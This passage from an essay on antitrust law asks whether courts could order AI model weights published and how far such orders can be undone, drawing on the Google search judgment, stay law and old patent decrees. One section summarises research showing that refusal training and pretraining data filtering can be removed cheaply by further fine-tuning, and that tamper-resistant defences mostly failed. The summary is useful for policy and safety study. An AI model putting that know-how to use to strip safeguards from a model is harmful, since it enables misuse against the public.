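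| Withdrawal | The owner can shut the model down | Lapses for every copy already downloaded |
| Takedown by hosting sites | Unnecessary | Survives in part: large sites can remove the easiest copies to find |
| Licence suits | The owner can sue, but cutting off access is quicker | Survive in part, against identifiable users who break the terms |
| Limits on computing power | The owner supplies the computing power | Survive in part: providers can refuse customers, and governments can restrict chip exports |

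The need for computing power restrains large businesses more than individuals. A company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips, and its suppliers know who it is. A person who wants to run a 60-gigabyte model privately can rent a single high-end chip by the hour. Smaller models don't need a rented chip. 10a Labs describes models with 3 to 8 billion weights as the easiest to run on laptops and consumer graphics cards.

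The partial controls therefore work best against the companies that the remedy was supposed to help. A start-up that sells a product based on the published model, unlike an anonymous fraudster, has a registered office and a cloud provider, so it will usually obey a court. If a court reversed its order because the model proved dangerous, it might remove the new competitors but leave the fraudsters with their copies.

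### Taking a model out of products

Even a company that wants to stop using a model may need months to do so. In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House of Representatives' committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a user can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. The committee warned that tracing these derivatives is much harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work".

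The news article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gave a longer estimate, reporting a warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the chairmen's foreword, those figures describe an earlier case, in which rural phone companies bought cheap Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same pattern. They may be right about the economy as a whole, since many companies would have to discover that they had a Chinese model before they could replace it. For a single company that knows which model it is running, months seem more realistic. It would have to choose another model, repeat its fine-tuning and test every product again.

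Rivals that had built on a model published under an antitrust order would bear the same costs. That gives courts another reason to hesitate before reversing such an order, even when those rivals are easy to identify and willing to obey.

The committee also notes that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either policy could affect future models, but American companies would still have the ones they have already downloaded.

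### Making a model safer before release

If nobody can recall a published model, the remaining option is to publish a less dangerous one. Developers normally train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. Researchers have therefore tried to make the refusals harder to remove.

Developers can filter a model's training data so that it never learns certain things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on language models trained on text without material on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities, and the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as ten times more effective against such attempts than defences added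 after training.

Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data and enough skill could reverse that filtering for under $100 of computing time. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks. But further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, for only about $80 even on the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so undoing the filter on a leading model would presumably cost more, though still very little compared with training one from scratch.

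Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues find that it can prevent a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does not durably prevent simpler behaviour such as abusive language. One attempt to use filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking is an especially difficult case because attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it.

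A second approach, tamper-resistant training, changes the model itself so that later attempts to alter its behaviour fail or take much longer. The results so far are poor. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests, covered 21 open-weight language models and nine kinds of tampering, and the defences developers had added after the main training mostly failed.

These experiments do not address the situation an antitrust court would probably face, which is ordering the release of a model that already exists. Filtering that model's training data would require paying to train it again, and the new model would differ from the one the monopolist sells and might be worse. A monitor would have to decide which differences were genuine safety measures and which were the firm's attempts to give rivals an inferior product.

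Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that might suit an antitrust remedy better. Developers can train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject is concentrated in a small part of its weights, then delete that part before release. A single training run would produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for the public. The firm would have to plan this before training began, so a court could require it only for models not yet trained.

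Hardening might well reduce the harm from a release, and an $80 cost will deter some people who would otherwise have misused a model for free. But hardening doesn't let the owner recall the model. If someone defeats the protection a month after publication, the owner can't strengthen it in the copies people already have.

### Old models

Some people will object that AI models go out of date so quickly that a court may not care for long that it has permanently lost control of one. The archive page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes the model as several generations behind and says it is kept there for purposes such as testing old software. DeepInfra, a company that rents out hosted models, says on its page *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* that it now redirects requests for the model to a newer one because of low usage. Laufer and colleagues also found that the ten largest model families grew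 along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again.

However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 6 million downloads a month when it was almost two years old. Newer versions existed, but users had built hundreds of derivatives on the old one and evidently saw no need to switch. A model far from the frontier can still be good enough for what people want to do with it.

The age of a published model also affects competition and safety differently. Rivals soon need a newer model to keep up, but a fraudster only needs one that can write a convincing message, and the same model will still do that just as well in five years. The harm from the old release fades only if the public's defences improve or criminals switch to something newer.

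The switch to a newer model can happen fast. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. If a court had ordered the developer to publish the model's weights in April, attackers would have gained a head start of roughly five months. The release would have been permanent, but most of the damage would probably have come in those five months, before defenders had time to fix the weaknesses such a model can find.

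## What the Google search judgment shares, and how it can be stopped

Judge Mehta's order in the Google search case is the closest thing to a test of these problems. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and search text ads, largely by paying companies such as Apple and Mozilla to make it the default search engine. These deals brought Google far more queries than its rivals received, and it learned from them how to improve its results, which attracted more users. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on December 5, restricts such deals and makes Google share some of what it gained from them.

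The judgment requires Google to give rivals copies of certain data and to answer some of their users' searches from its own computers. If an appeals court overturned the judgment, Google could stop answering those searches the same day, but its rivals would still have any data it had already delivered.

### What rivals receive

Only a qualified competitor can receive what Google must share under the judgment. A qualified competitor is a company that offers, or might soon offer, a search engine, search ads or a general question-answering AI product in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security.

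| | Price | Delivery | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index data | Google's cost of supplying one more copy | Within 30 days of certification, unless the court allows longer | No sale or sharing without permission |
| User data | Google's cost of supplying one more copy | At least twice | No sale or sharing without permission |
| Search results | No worse than Google's other customers get | Through an API, under a five-year licence | US queries from human users, up to a falling share of the rival's total |
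| Search text ads | No worse than Google's other customers get | Under a five-year licence | US queries from human users |

The index is Google's database of web pages. For each page, a rival gets an identification number, the address, a note of any duplicates, the dates when Google first saw the page and last visited it, a spam score and a device-type flag. This data mostly helps the rival decide which pages to visit and which to avoid. The rival doesn't get copies of the pages or Google's ranking of them, so it still has to visit them and build its own index.

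The judgment sets no schedule for repeating this disclosure. Public Knowledge, a non-profit group that filed a brief in support of the remedies, describes the release of spam scores as a one-time event. Once Google has delivered the list, cancelling the duty would achieve almost nothing, because the rival would keep the list. Parts of it would go out of date quickly. Many page addresses stay the same for years, but a spam score from last year is little use for judging a site that spammers took over last week.

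The user data is more valuable and more sensitive. Google collects it from Americans' searches to build GLUE, a statistical model of how people respond to results, and RankEmbed, an AI model that helps rank pages. The court will decide how many times Google delivers the data after consulting the plaintiffs and a five-member Technical Committee of experts, based partly on how useful the data still is once Google has altered it to protect privacy.

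Ending the duty would stop only future deliveries. A rival that had already received one would keep a record of what people searched for and clicked on up to that date, and might already have trained its own ranking system on that record. Mehta expects rivals to do this. The plaintiffs worried that the licence would let rivals use the data only to serve results, but he responded in the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that it also lets them improve their algorithms, as long as the aim is a competitive product in the relevant markets. A rival would keep those improvements even if it later deleted all the data.

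The judgment does not require Google to hand over its AI models. Its user-data section does not require Google to disclose "intellectual property or trade secrets, such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs". LLMs are large language models, and post-training is the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things. The clause should also protect an unreleased model that has not been post-trained, because post-trained LLMs are only an example and an unreleased model would surely count as a trade secret. The clause formally limits only the user-data duty, but no other part of the judgment requires Google to hand over a model.

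### Search results as a temporary service

Of the things the judgment requires Google to share, search results are the easiest to cut off, because Google's index and ranking software stay on its own computers. When someone types a query into a rival's search engine, the rival can send it to Google through an API and receive ranked links, spelling corrections, maps and images. Mehta described this service as a "bridge" that lets rivals offer good results while they build their own systems.

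In the first year, a rival may use the service for at most 40% of its US queries. This limit then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set. Google may not let a rival exceed it, presumably because a rival that depended entirely on Google would not be much of a competitor.

If the service ended early, the rival would lose the results at once and probably some of its users soon after. It would keep whatever it had built in the meantime, and it has to build something because the limit keeps falling. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* points out that the remedies supply only a small part of what a competitive search service needs. A rival that had kept to the schedule would therefore be much better prepared for a cut-off in the fourth year than in the first.

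A rival could defeat this arrangement by saving enough answers to build a record of how Google ranks the web, and no court could switch that record off. The judgment makes this harder by excluding synthetic queries, which are queries that software generates. Without that rule, a company could send Google millions of invented questions and record the replies. Google may also apply its ordinary commercial restrictions on indexing results and on scraping them, which means copying them in bulk. Rivals may not supply the results to other search companies. The owner of a hosted AI model has a similar problem, because customers can train their own models on its answers.

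Google also wanted to stop rivals from training language models on its search results. Mehta agreed that they shouldn't, and wrote in a footnote that he did not think the judgment allowed it. The footnote may not be enough, because he had stressed earlier in the opinion that the judgment is what binds the parties, and the judgment does not explicitly ban such training. It also forbids Google from restricting rivals' use of the results more than its most lenient existing contract does. The licence's drafters would be wise to include the ban.

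If Google believes in good faith that a rival has breached its search-results licence, it may use its rights under the contract immediately, as long as it tells the Technical Committee at the same time. With ads, it must first notify the committee and the plaintiffs, then wait two weeks or longer if the plaintiffs ask the court to step in. Search engines earn most of their money from ads, so a wrongful cut-off could ruin a small company before a judge had looked at the case.

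### Nobody yet has to give the data back

The data's licence bars a rival from selling or sharing it unless the Technical Committee or the court agrees. The rival may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search text ads or an AI product. The plaintiffs wanted rivals to have more freedom, for example to share data with a joint venture partner. They could not describe a specific case when asked when a rival might reasonably sell the data. Mehta kept the ban but allowed rivals to ask for exceptions.

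The judgment does not require a rival to return or delete the data if its licence ends, it loses its certification or an appeal court rules for Google. Mehta left the detailed terms to a template, which the plaintiffs and the committee were due to submit by early August 2026, with input from Google. No version seems to be public as of early December. The drafters could still require deletion in each of these situations, and it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

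The licence matters because the rivals are not parties to the case. The court can order Google directly, but its power over DuckDuckGo or OpenAI comes mostly from the terms they accept in exchange for access. If those terms don't require deletion, Google would need some other legal basis to demand it.

A similar gap could affect the search results. The judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years, but each licence for results or ads lasts five years from the day the rival signs it. Google proposed that all licences should end with the judgment. Mehta refused, because Google could then drag out negotiations and a rival that qualified late would get little benefit. A rival that signs in January 2032 could receive Google's results until January 2037. If an appeal court overturned the judgment before then, Google would want to stop supplying results, and the rival would cite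 its five-year contract. A sensible licence would state that it ends if the judgment is reversed.

Mehta kept the power to modify any provision at any time. For four years after the judgment expires, the plaintiffs can bring evidence that Google violated it and ask for at least four more years of compliance. The federal government, the states and Google can end the judgment early if they agree that it is no longer needed to restore competition. These powers are broad, but they mostly affect what Google must do in the future.

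### Why rivals must requalify every year

The parties argued about how to catch a company that qualifies and then misbehaves. Google warned that "the incentives for mischief" would be enormous, since a company could promise to build a search engine, collect the data and drop the plan, or just put its own name on Google's results. The plaintiffs called annual recertification red tape and preferred to audit companies that looked suspicious.

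Mehta sided with Google because an audit usually comes too late. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. The security audits remain, so a rival faces both checks. In the European Union, where Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission relies on anonymisation, contractual protections and a yearly audit.

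Recertification limits the damage to roughly a year's worth of deliveries. It does nothing about the data a company received before failing recertification, which is most worrying when the data is about people. Mehta thought the user data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after Google applied the privacy safeguards. If a rival leaked it, the plaintiffs could refuse to recertify the company, but that would not help the people whose searches became public.

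### What a stay is for

An appeal can take years, and a losing party normally has to obey the judgment in the meantime. A stay pending appeal suspends the judgment, or part of it, until the higher court rules. The Supreme Court set out the American test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). A court considers whether the party asking for the stay is likely to win its appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially harm others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most.

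A court can refuse a stay even when the applicant faces irreparable harm. Mehta had already made this point when he denied Apple's request to pause the remedies proceedings while it appealed his refusal to let it take part. His order, reposted as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *A United States Court Denied Apple's Emergency Motion for Stay*, quotes *Nken* for the rule that a stay "is not a matter of right".

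*Nken* itself depended partly on whether deportation could be reversed. Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian, wanted to stay in the United States while he appealed against deportation. The Supreme Court reasoned that deportation is not always irreparable, because people who win their appeals can come back. The government had told the justices that it helped such people return. In 2012 it admitted that it had not done so consistently, so the Court had been misinformed about whether people who were legally allowed to return could do so in practice.

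Trade secrets make the problem worse. A secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and a court can't make them forget it. Suppose Google delivers its index data in March and wins its appeal in September. The appeal court can rule that Google never owed anyone the data and stop further deliveries, but competitors will already have spent six months building on what they received. Google could demand deletion if the licence provides for it, but it could not easily prove what competitors had learned, and it has no obvious way to recover its losses from the government.

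### Google's request

*Google seeks partial stay of US search monopoly suit ruling* (Vasant, 2026) reports that Google appealed on January 16, 2026 and asked Mehta for a partial stay the same day. It did not ask him to suspend the limits on its distribution contracts. According to PYMNTS, Google offered to do "everything short of turning over its data" or supplying results and ads to rivals.

That division nearly matches the line between what a court could and couldn't undo. If Google won its appeal, it could sign longer contracts again, though it might have lost some customers by then, but it couldn't make its data secret again. The search results fit this pattern less well, because Google can stop supplying them. Google objected that supplying them would cause harm during the appeal, including fraud on rivals' sites that it would struggle to detect and that would cost its advertisers money.

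Google argued that "confidentiality will be lost for all time" once the data is disclosed, and that this would take away its right to a meaningful appeal. Elizabeth Reid, its head of search, described the index as the result of more than 25 years of investment and warned that spammers could use the spam scores to get past Google's defences.

Public Knowledge replied that this argument "proves too much", since any defendant ordered to share information could make it and stays would become automatic. It also doubted that the index data was secret, since it largely concerns public web pages, and noted that Google keeps revising its spam scores. Public Knowledge is right that a judge should not grant a stay merely because an order involves disclosure. But a common harm can still be irreparable, and the brief offers no way to make the data secret again. In February, Google objected that the plaintiffs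 had not explained how the consequences "could be undone" if it won, as quoted in MLex's *Google files reply supporting partial stay of US search monopoly suit ruling* (2026).

Public Knowledge had a stronger argument about the harm from delay. AI chatbots had given rivals their first real chance in years to compete in search, and the group feared that Google would close it off during the appeal. Google had announced a deal to supply the AI models behind Apple's Siri four days before it appealed. If Google lost, it could by then have a second dominant position, and the effects of a stay that allowed this would be as hard to undo as a disclosure.

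The precedents don't settle the matter. In 2019 an appeal court paused an order that would have forced the chip maker Qualcomm to change how it licensed its patents. Qualcomm won its appeal the following year, so the stay spared it from rewriting its contracts unnecessarily. But in Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's Android app store, the remedies included sharing the store's app catalogue with rival stores, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) for October 6 denied Google a partial stay without giving reasons.

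### The denial, and the 45 days' notice

The government opposed the stay for the time being but was willing to let Google ask again later. It argued that the sharing was still many months away, because the Technical Committee, the parties and the court had to settle the details first. The harms Google feared were therefore "not imminent", as MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order* reported.

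Mehta accepted this on May 7, 2026. He wrote that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference" for the harms. The licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the competitors were "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. He did not decide whether disclosing the data would cause irreparable harm. He denied the request without prejudice, so Google may renew it.

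To make that possible, Mehta ordered the Justice Department to give Google and the court 45 days' notice before any qualified competitor can start using the data or the search results. This notice requirement, which MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) includes in its summary, may be the most useful safeguard in the case. The court can reconsider just before the step it can't reverse, when it knows who will receive the data and on what terms. Mehta therefore didn't have to guess at those facts when he ruled, and the wait did not harm Google.

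The arrangement disadvantages rivals because a company that has spent months qualifying could still have to wait for a second round of argument about a stay, and possibly for the end of the appeal.

### Two European orders

European Union courts have faced the same question and answered it both ways. A firm that wants to suspend a Commission decision must present a serious legal case and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the interests on each side. Bo Vesterdorf, president of what was then the Court of First Instance, applied this test to two orders that required dominant firms to share something valuable.

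IMS Health sold data on drug sales in Germany. It divided the country into 1,860 areas, and drug companies had grown so used to this map that competitors struggled to sell them data in any other format. In July 2001, while still investigating, the European Commission ordered IMS to license the map to competitors as an interim measure. Bo Vesterdorf, president of the EU's Court of First Instance, suspended the order that October. He found that IMS had raised a serious dispute about when a firm must license its copyright, and that licensing would probably change the market in ways that would be very hard to undo if IMS won. The Commission withdrew the measure in 2003.

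In March 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the information that other companies' servers needed to work properly with Windows. Microsoft argued, much as Google would two decades later, that disclosing a secret cannot be undone. Vesterdorf refused to suspend the order in December 2004. He did not accept that losing secrecy was serious harm in itself, and he thought Microsoft had failed to prove that rivals would clone its products or that the market would change irreversibly. The court upheld the disclosure order in 2007.

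The stage of each case probably mattered more to the outcome than secrecy did. IMS faced a provisional order that relied on a disputed legal theory, whereas Microsoft faced a final decision after an investigation of about five years. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because IMS won a suspension even though it had given its map to pharmacies and doctors free of charge, and Microsoft lost even though its information was secret. Microsoft also failed to show concretely how disclosure would harm it.

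The owner of an AI model could bring better evidence than Microsoft did. Microsoft's rivals received a description of how Windows communicates and had to write their own software to use it. Vesterdorf doubted that they could clone Windows from that documentation. Anyone who receives a model's weights has the working product and can copy it directly.

### Where the case stands

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeal court in Washington to uphold the finding that Google is a monopolist, but to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported that the states want a ban on payments for default placement. Google wants the court to throw out the whole case. Its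 central argument is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Carrying out the judgment has been slow. The plaintiffs and the Technical Committee were supposed to submit templates for the search-results and ads licences by early April, but in May Mehta still considered the terms unsettled. Much of that month went to a dispute over what Google may see of the information other companies give the committee.

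A company that wants to qualify has to explain how it plans to compete with Google. A group of states led by Colorado wanted to keep these plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless the court had reviewed them first, while Google wanted its outside lawyers to see them automatically. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29 adopted a middle course proposed by the federal government. Google can have the information the committee relied on only if it believes in good faith that it needs this to evaluate the company's certification, and the court can settle any dispute. Secrets can leak in both directions, and a start-up whose plans reached Google's product teams would have no better chance of recovering them than Google would have of recovering its leaked index data.

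Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that in October 2026 Google accused the enforcers of demanding measures beyond what the court had ordered. There is no public sign that any rival has received data or search results under the judgment. If the appeal court rules before any rival receives them, Google will have had most of the benefit of a stay without being granted one. The court would not have to retrieve any data, but rivals would have gained nothing from this part of the judgment more than a year after Mehta signed it.

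### If the data were weights

If Mehta had ordered Google to deliver the weights of its Gemini model to qualified competitors on the same terms, the checks before delivery would work as well as they do now. The plaintiffs, advised by the committee, could still examine a company's security and its plans to compete, and refuse to certify it if it posed a risk to national security. The security standards would need to be far stricter, since a single theft could put the model on the internet permanently.

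Most of the checks after delivery would be weaker for model weights. A company that failed its annual recertification would not receive the next model but could keep running the one it had, unless its licence required it to stop and delete the file. The cap on queries, the ban on synthetic queries and the limits on scraping would not work, because they depend on every request passing through Google's computers, and a company with its own copy of a model can run it without sending Google anything. The missing deletion clause, a drafting problem for search data, would become a serious fault, because a model keeps its abilities while search data goes stale.

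If Google had to publish the weights, certification would have no role, and the six-year term and the court's power to modify the judgment would matter only for later models.

The stay and the 45 days' notice would be unaffected, because they apply before the release. Google would also have a much stronger claim to a stay than it had in May. Mehta could tell Google to apply again later because he didn't yet know what rivals would receive or who they would be. With publication, the court would know that anyone who wanted the whole model could have it. The court would also weigh harm to the public, and a judge who doubted the model's safety would have to consider what strangers might do with it if the appeal succeeded.

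A careful judge would therefore probably suspend an order to publish until the appeals were over, even if the finding of monopoly looked solid. The delay would remove much of the speed that makes publication attractive. In the search case, the earliest hearing date the parties requested was a year after the judgment, so a model that was new when Mehta signed it would have been a year old before the appeal judges heard arguments.

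## The competition case for access that cannot be withdrawn

Even if appeals delayed publication by a year, rivals would end up with a model nobody could take away from them. Supporters of publication can argue that this is an advantage, because a rival will invest in products based on the monopolist's model only if it expects to keep the model. The monopolist has a reason to degrade or end any access it controls, because it competes with the rivals who use it. A court can order the monopolist to treat rivals fairly, but supervision is expensive and leaves years for lobbying. Publication would avoid these problems because rivals with their own copies of the weights don't need the monopolist's cooperation.

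Most of this is partly right. The weakest step is the idea that access has to be permanent before anyone will invest.

### How long rivals need access

Take a start-up that could spend $10 million adapting a model for hospitals and then earn $4 million a year from it for five years. If s is the chance that its access survives each year, its expected earnings in millions of dollars are:

4 × (s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵)

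With secure access, s is 1 and the start-up expects to earn $20 million. If there is a 30% chance each year that the supplier cuts it off, s is 0.7 and expected earnings fall to about $7.8 million, so the investment would lose money. The start-up breaks even at a yearly cutoff risk of about 22%.

The risk of losing access can therefore deter investment, but this start-up needs access for only five years, so a licence that the supplier couldn't end during that time would be worth as much to it as a permanent copy. AI models age quickly, and a company that competes on having the best model may not want the same one for even that long. A permanent copy is worth more to a company with a stable task, such as reading invoices, or to one that needs a regulator's approval each time it changes models.

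Companies also invest without secure access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Cursor, which combines models from several developers, and the software company Notion, which built a feature on Anthropic's API. Both companies presumably accept the risk of losing access because other developers would sell to them. A monopolised market may have no comparable model to switch to, so secure access matters most in the cases where a court would be choosing a remedy.

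Publication would also give the start-up's competitors the same model. Nobody patented penicillin, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit said in *Charles Pfizer & Co., Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1968) that its makers competed fiercely for marginal profits. That was good for patients, but a start-up deciding whether to risk $10 million might prefer a licence that fewer companies had.

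### A supplier that competes with its customers

A company that supplies a rival gains when the rival's users switch to its own product, but loses the fees the rival paid to serve them. If it earns $2 a month from each of the rival's users and $10 from each of its own, it profits from ruining the rival's service once more than a fifth of those users switch. A monopolist can expect most of them to switch, because they have few alternatives. AI developers have cut off competing customers before, and a court would find it harder to detect slower answers or late access to new versions than a cutoff.

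This worry is much weaker when the supplier and its customer don't compete for the same users. A developer that earns its money from API fees wants its customers to do well. A court would have to look at what else the monopolist sells before deciding that rivals need their own copies of the weights.

### Supervision and lobbying

A 1953 order against General Electric shows how much a permanent remedy can reduce the need for supervision. Phillip Forman, a federal judge in New Jersey, had found that GE and six other companies had monopolised the making of light bulbs. In one sentence of *United States v. General Electric Co* (1953), he ordered them to dedicate their existing patents on bulbs and bulb parts to the public, so that anyone could use the inventions for free.

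Forman instead ordered licences for patents on the machines that make bulbs, and these licences needed pages of rules. An applicant had to ask in writing, and the owner would name a royalty. If they couldn't agree within 60 days, the applicant could ask the court to set one, and either side could ask for an interim rate. An independent auditor could inspect the licensee's books. A licensee could also switch to the terms of any better licence the owner had granted to someone else.

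The lobbying part of the argument is less convincing, because the lobbying in the AT&T case succeeded before there was any order to supervise. The government sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing company. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the Department of Defense lobbied intensely against a break-up because it considered the company vital to national defence. The 1956 settlement left AT&T intact.

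An AI developer threatened with losing exclusive control of its best model would probably find similar allies. Publication would end the lobbying, but until then the developer would probably lobby harder than it would against a licence, because it could never regain that control.

### What a copy leaves out

Rivals with their own copies would still want newer models eventually. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025. In 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Companies that had built on Llama could keep using it, but had to look elsewhere for a newer model they could download.

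A company that uses a particular model also learns how to get good results from it, where it tends to fail and how to test it. Xu and colleagues point out that released weights can preserve a company's access while this expertise remains specific to one family of models. A rival that depended on the monopolist's released model might therefore find it hard to switch to another company's, even though no contract prevented the switch.

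### Lasting remedies in earlier cases

American courts have imposed permanent remedies before, though often reluctantly. The best known is divestiture. In a 1947 case against National Lead, which made titanium pigments, the U.S. Supreme Court held that splitting up working businesses without more evidence would be an abuse of discretion. Forman left out the divestiture of GE's domestic business that the government had proposed. Some companies agreed to give up physical assets. One consent judgment, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, required a manufacturer of melamine, a chemical used in plastics, to sell or lease its plant, or sell the equipment, and to supply the know-how at cost.

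Judges who would not break up a company often ordered it to license its patents instead. The main precedent against requiring such licences without royalties is the case of Hartford-Empire, which controlled patents on machines that feed molten glass into moulds. It and other leading glass companies had used their patents to decide who could make which kinds of glassware. The trial judge declined to dissolve Hartford-Empire but ordered the companies to license their existing patents without royalties until they expired, and to supply drawings of the machines at cost plus a reasonable profit.

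In *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court struck out these terms as confiscation. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that even if a company had abused valid patents, it was difficult to say that "it must now dedicate them to the public". The government had challenged neither the patents' validity nor the size of the royalties. Roberts also noted that members of Congress had repeatedly proposed letting courts cancel misused patents since 1908, but Congress had never agreed. The Court allowed compulsory licences at reasonable royalties and deleted the duty to supply drawings. It did approve dedicating one patent to the public, but the patent's owner, Corning, had said it was willing to give it up.

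A developer ordered to publish its weights without payment would surely cite this case. A court could respond by ordering publication under a licence that required companies above a certain size to pay royalties. Anyone could still download the model, and the developer would collect royalties from the firms it could most easily identify. It would also risk having to repay them if the court later reversed the order.

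Forman got around *Hartford-Empire* eight years later. The Supreme Court had left open in *National Lead* whether a judge could ever order royalty-free licences, and he took this as permission to order them where the abuse was bad enough. GE had gained and kept its dominance largely through patents. Profits on bulbs were so thin that any royalty might keep small firms out, and those firms couldn't afford to challenge GE's "arsenal" of patents one at a time. *Time* reported that no court had previously ordered such a gift of patent rights in a contested antitrust suit. Four months earlier, Westinghouse had dedicated certain patents under a consent decree in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric & Manufacturing Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1953).

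GE asked Forman to order royalty-free licences rather than dedication. It argued that licences would help bulb makers just as much without benefiting companies in other industries. He refused, reasoning that GE had abused the patents and that any benefit to outsiders followed from the end of its monopoly. An AI developer could propose the same compromise with a better argument, because a stranger can do far more harm with a powerful AI model than with a light-bulb patent.

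### What followed the AT&T decree

In 1956 AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Bell's operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. The 1956 decree required Bell to license 7,820 patents for free, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. It also barred Bell from industries other than telecommunications.

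Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other companies built on Bell's patents. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the researchers compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that Bell didn't own. Over the first five years, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have, or about 1,000 extra times. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% for large, old companies. The researchers estimated that the resulting patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

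Other studies of freed patents have found anything from no effect, for gene patents, to a 50% rise in follow-on innovation after courts invalidated patents. The 17% figure comes from the working paper. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in the published article of the same title, also found a lasting increase in innovation.

However, both versions found the increase only outside telecommunications. The decree did little for the telephone equipment market, which was the subject of the lawsuit. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone but would have almost nobody to sell it to. A later antitrust case led AT&T to give up its local telephone companies in 1984, which separated the equipment maker from its main customers.

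Publishing weights could fail in the same way. If an AI monopolist also controls the phones, office software or search engine through which people reach AI products, rivals might have an excellent model but few users. A court would have to open those channels to them too. Publishing weights would help more in a market where rivals can already reach customers and lack only a competitive model.

The ban on Bell entering other industries also helped the decree succeed outside telecommunications. A young electronics company could build on Bell's research without worrying that Bell would compete with it. An AI developer that published a model could still enter its rivals' markets, unless the court barred it from doing so.

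Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but not by enough to cancel out what others gained. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this mild reaction to the fact that regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investment. An AI developer with no such guarantee might cut its research much more if it expected a court to give away the results. A court could limit this effect by ordering the release of an existing model without promising to take the next one. Forman did something similar with GE, which had to give up its existing bulb patents but could charge reasonable royalties on those it acquired over the next five years.

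### Patents, secrets and weights

Patents are an imperfect guide to model weights. The patent office publishes each patent when granting it, so anyone can read how the invention works, and patents at that time expired after 17 years. A court that freed a patent was therefore letting people use a published invention some years before the patent would have expired. Weights never expire and are secret until their owner releases them, so an order to publish gives away something that might otherwise never have become public. Published weights are also ready to run, while a company that read Bell's transistor patents still had to learn how to make transistors.

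Orders about industrial secrets are therefore more relevant, and courts made those narrower. In *National Lead*, the Supreme Court approved a duty to share written information about manufacturing methods, but only with licensees, for three years and at a reasonable charge. The order most similar to handing over weights concerned tetracycline, then the best-selling antibiotic in America.

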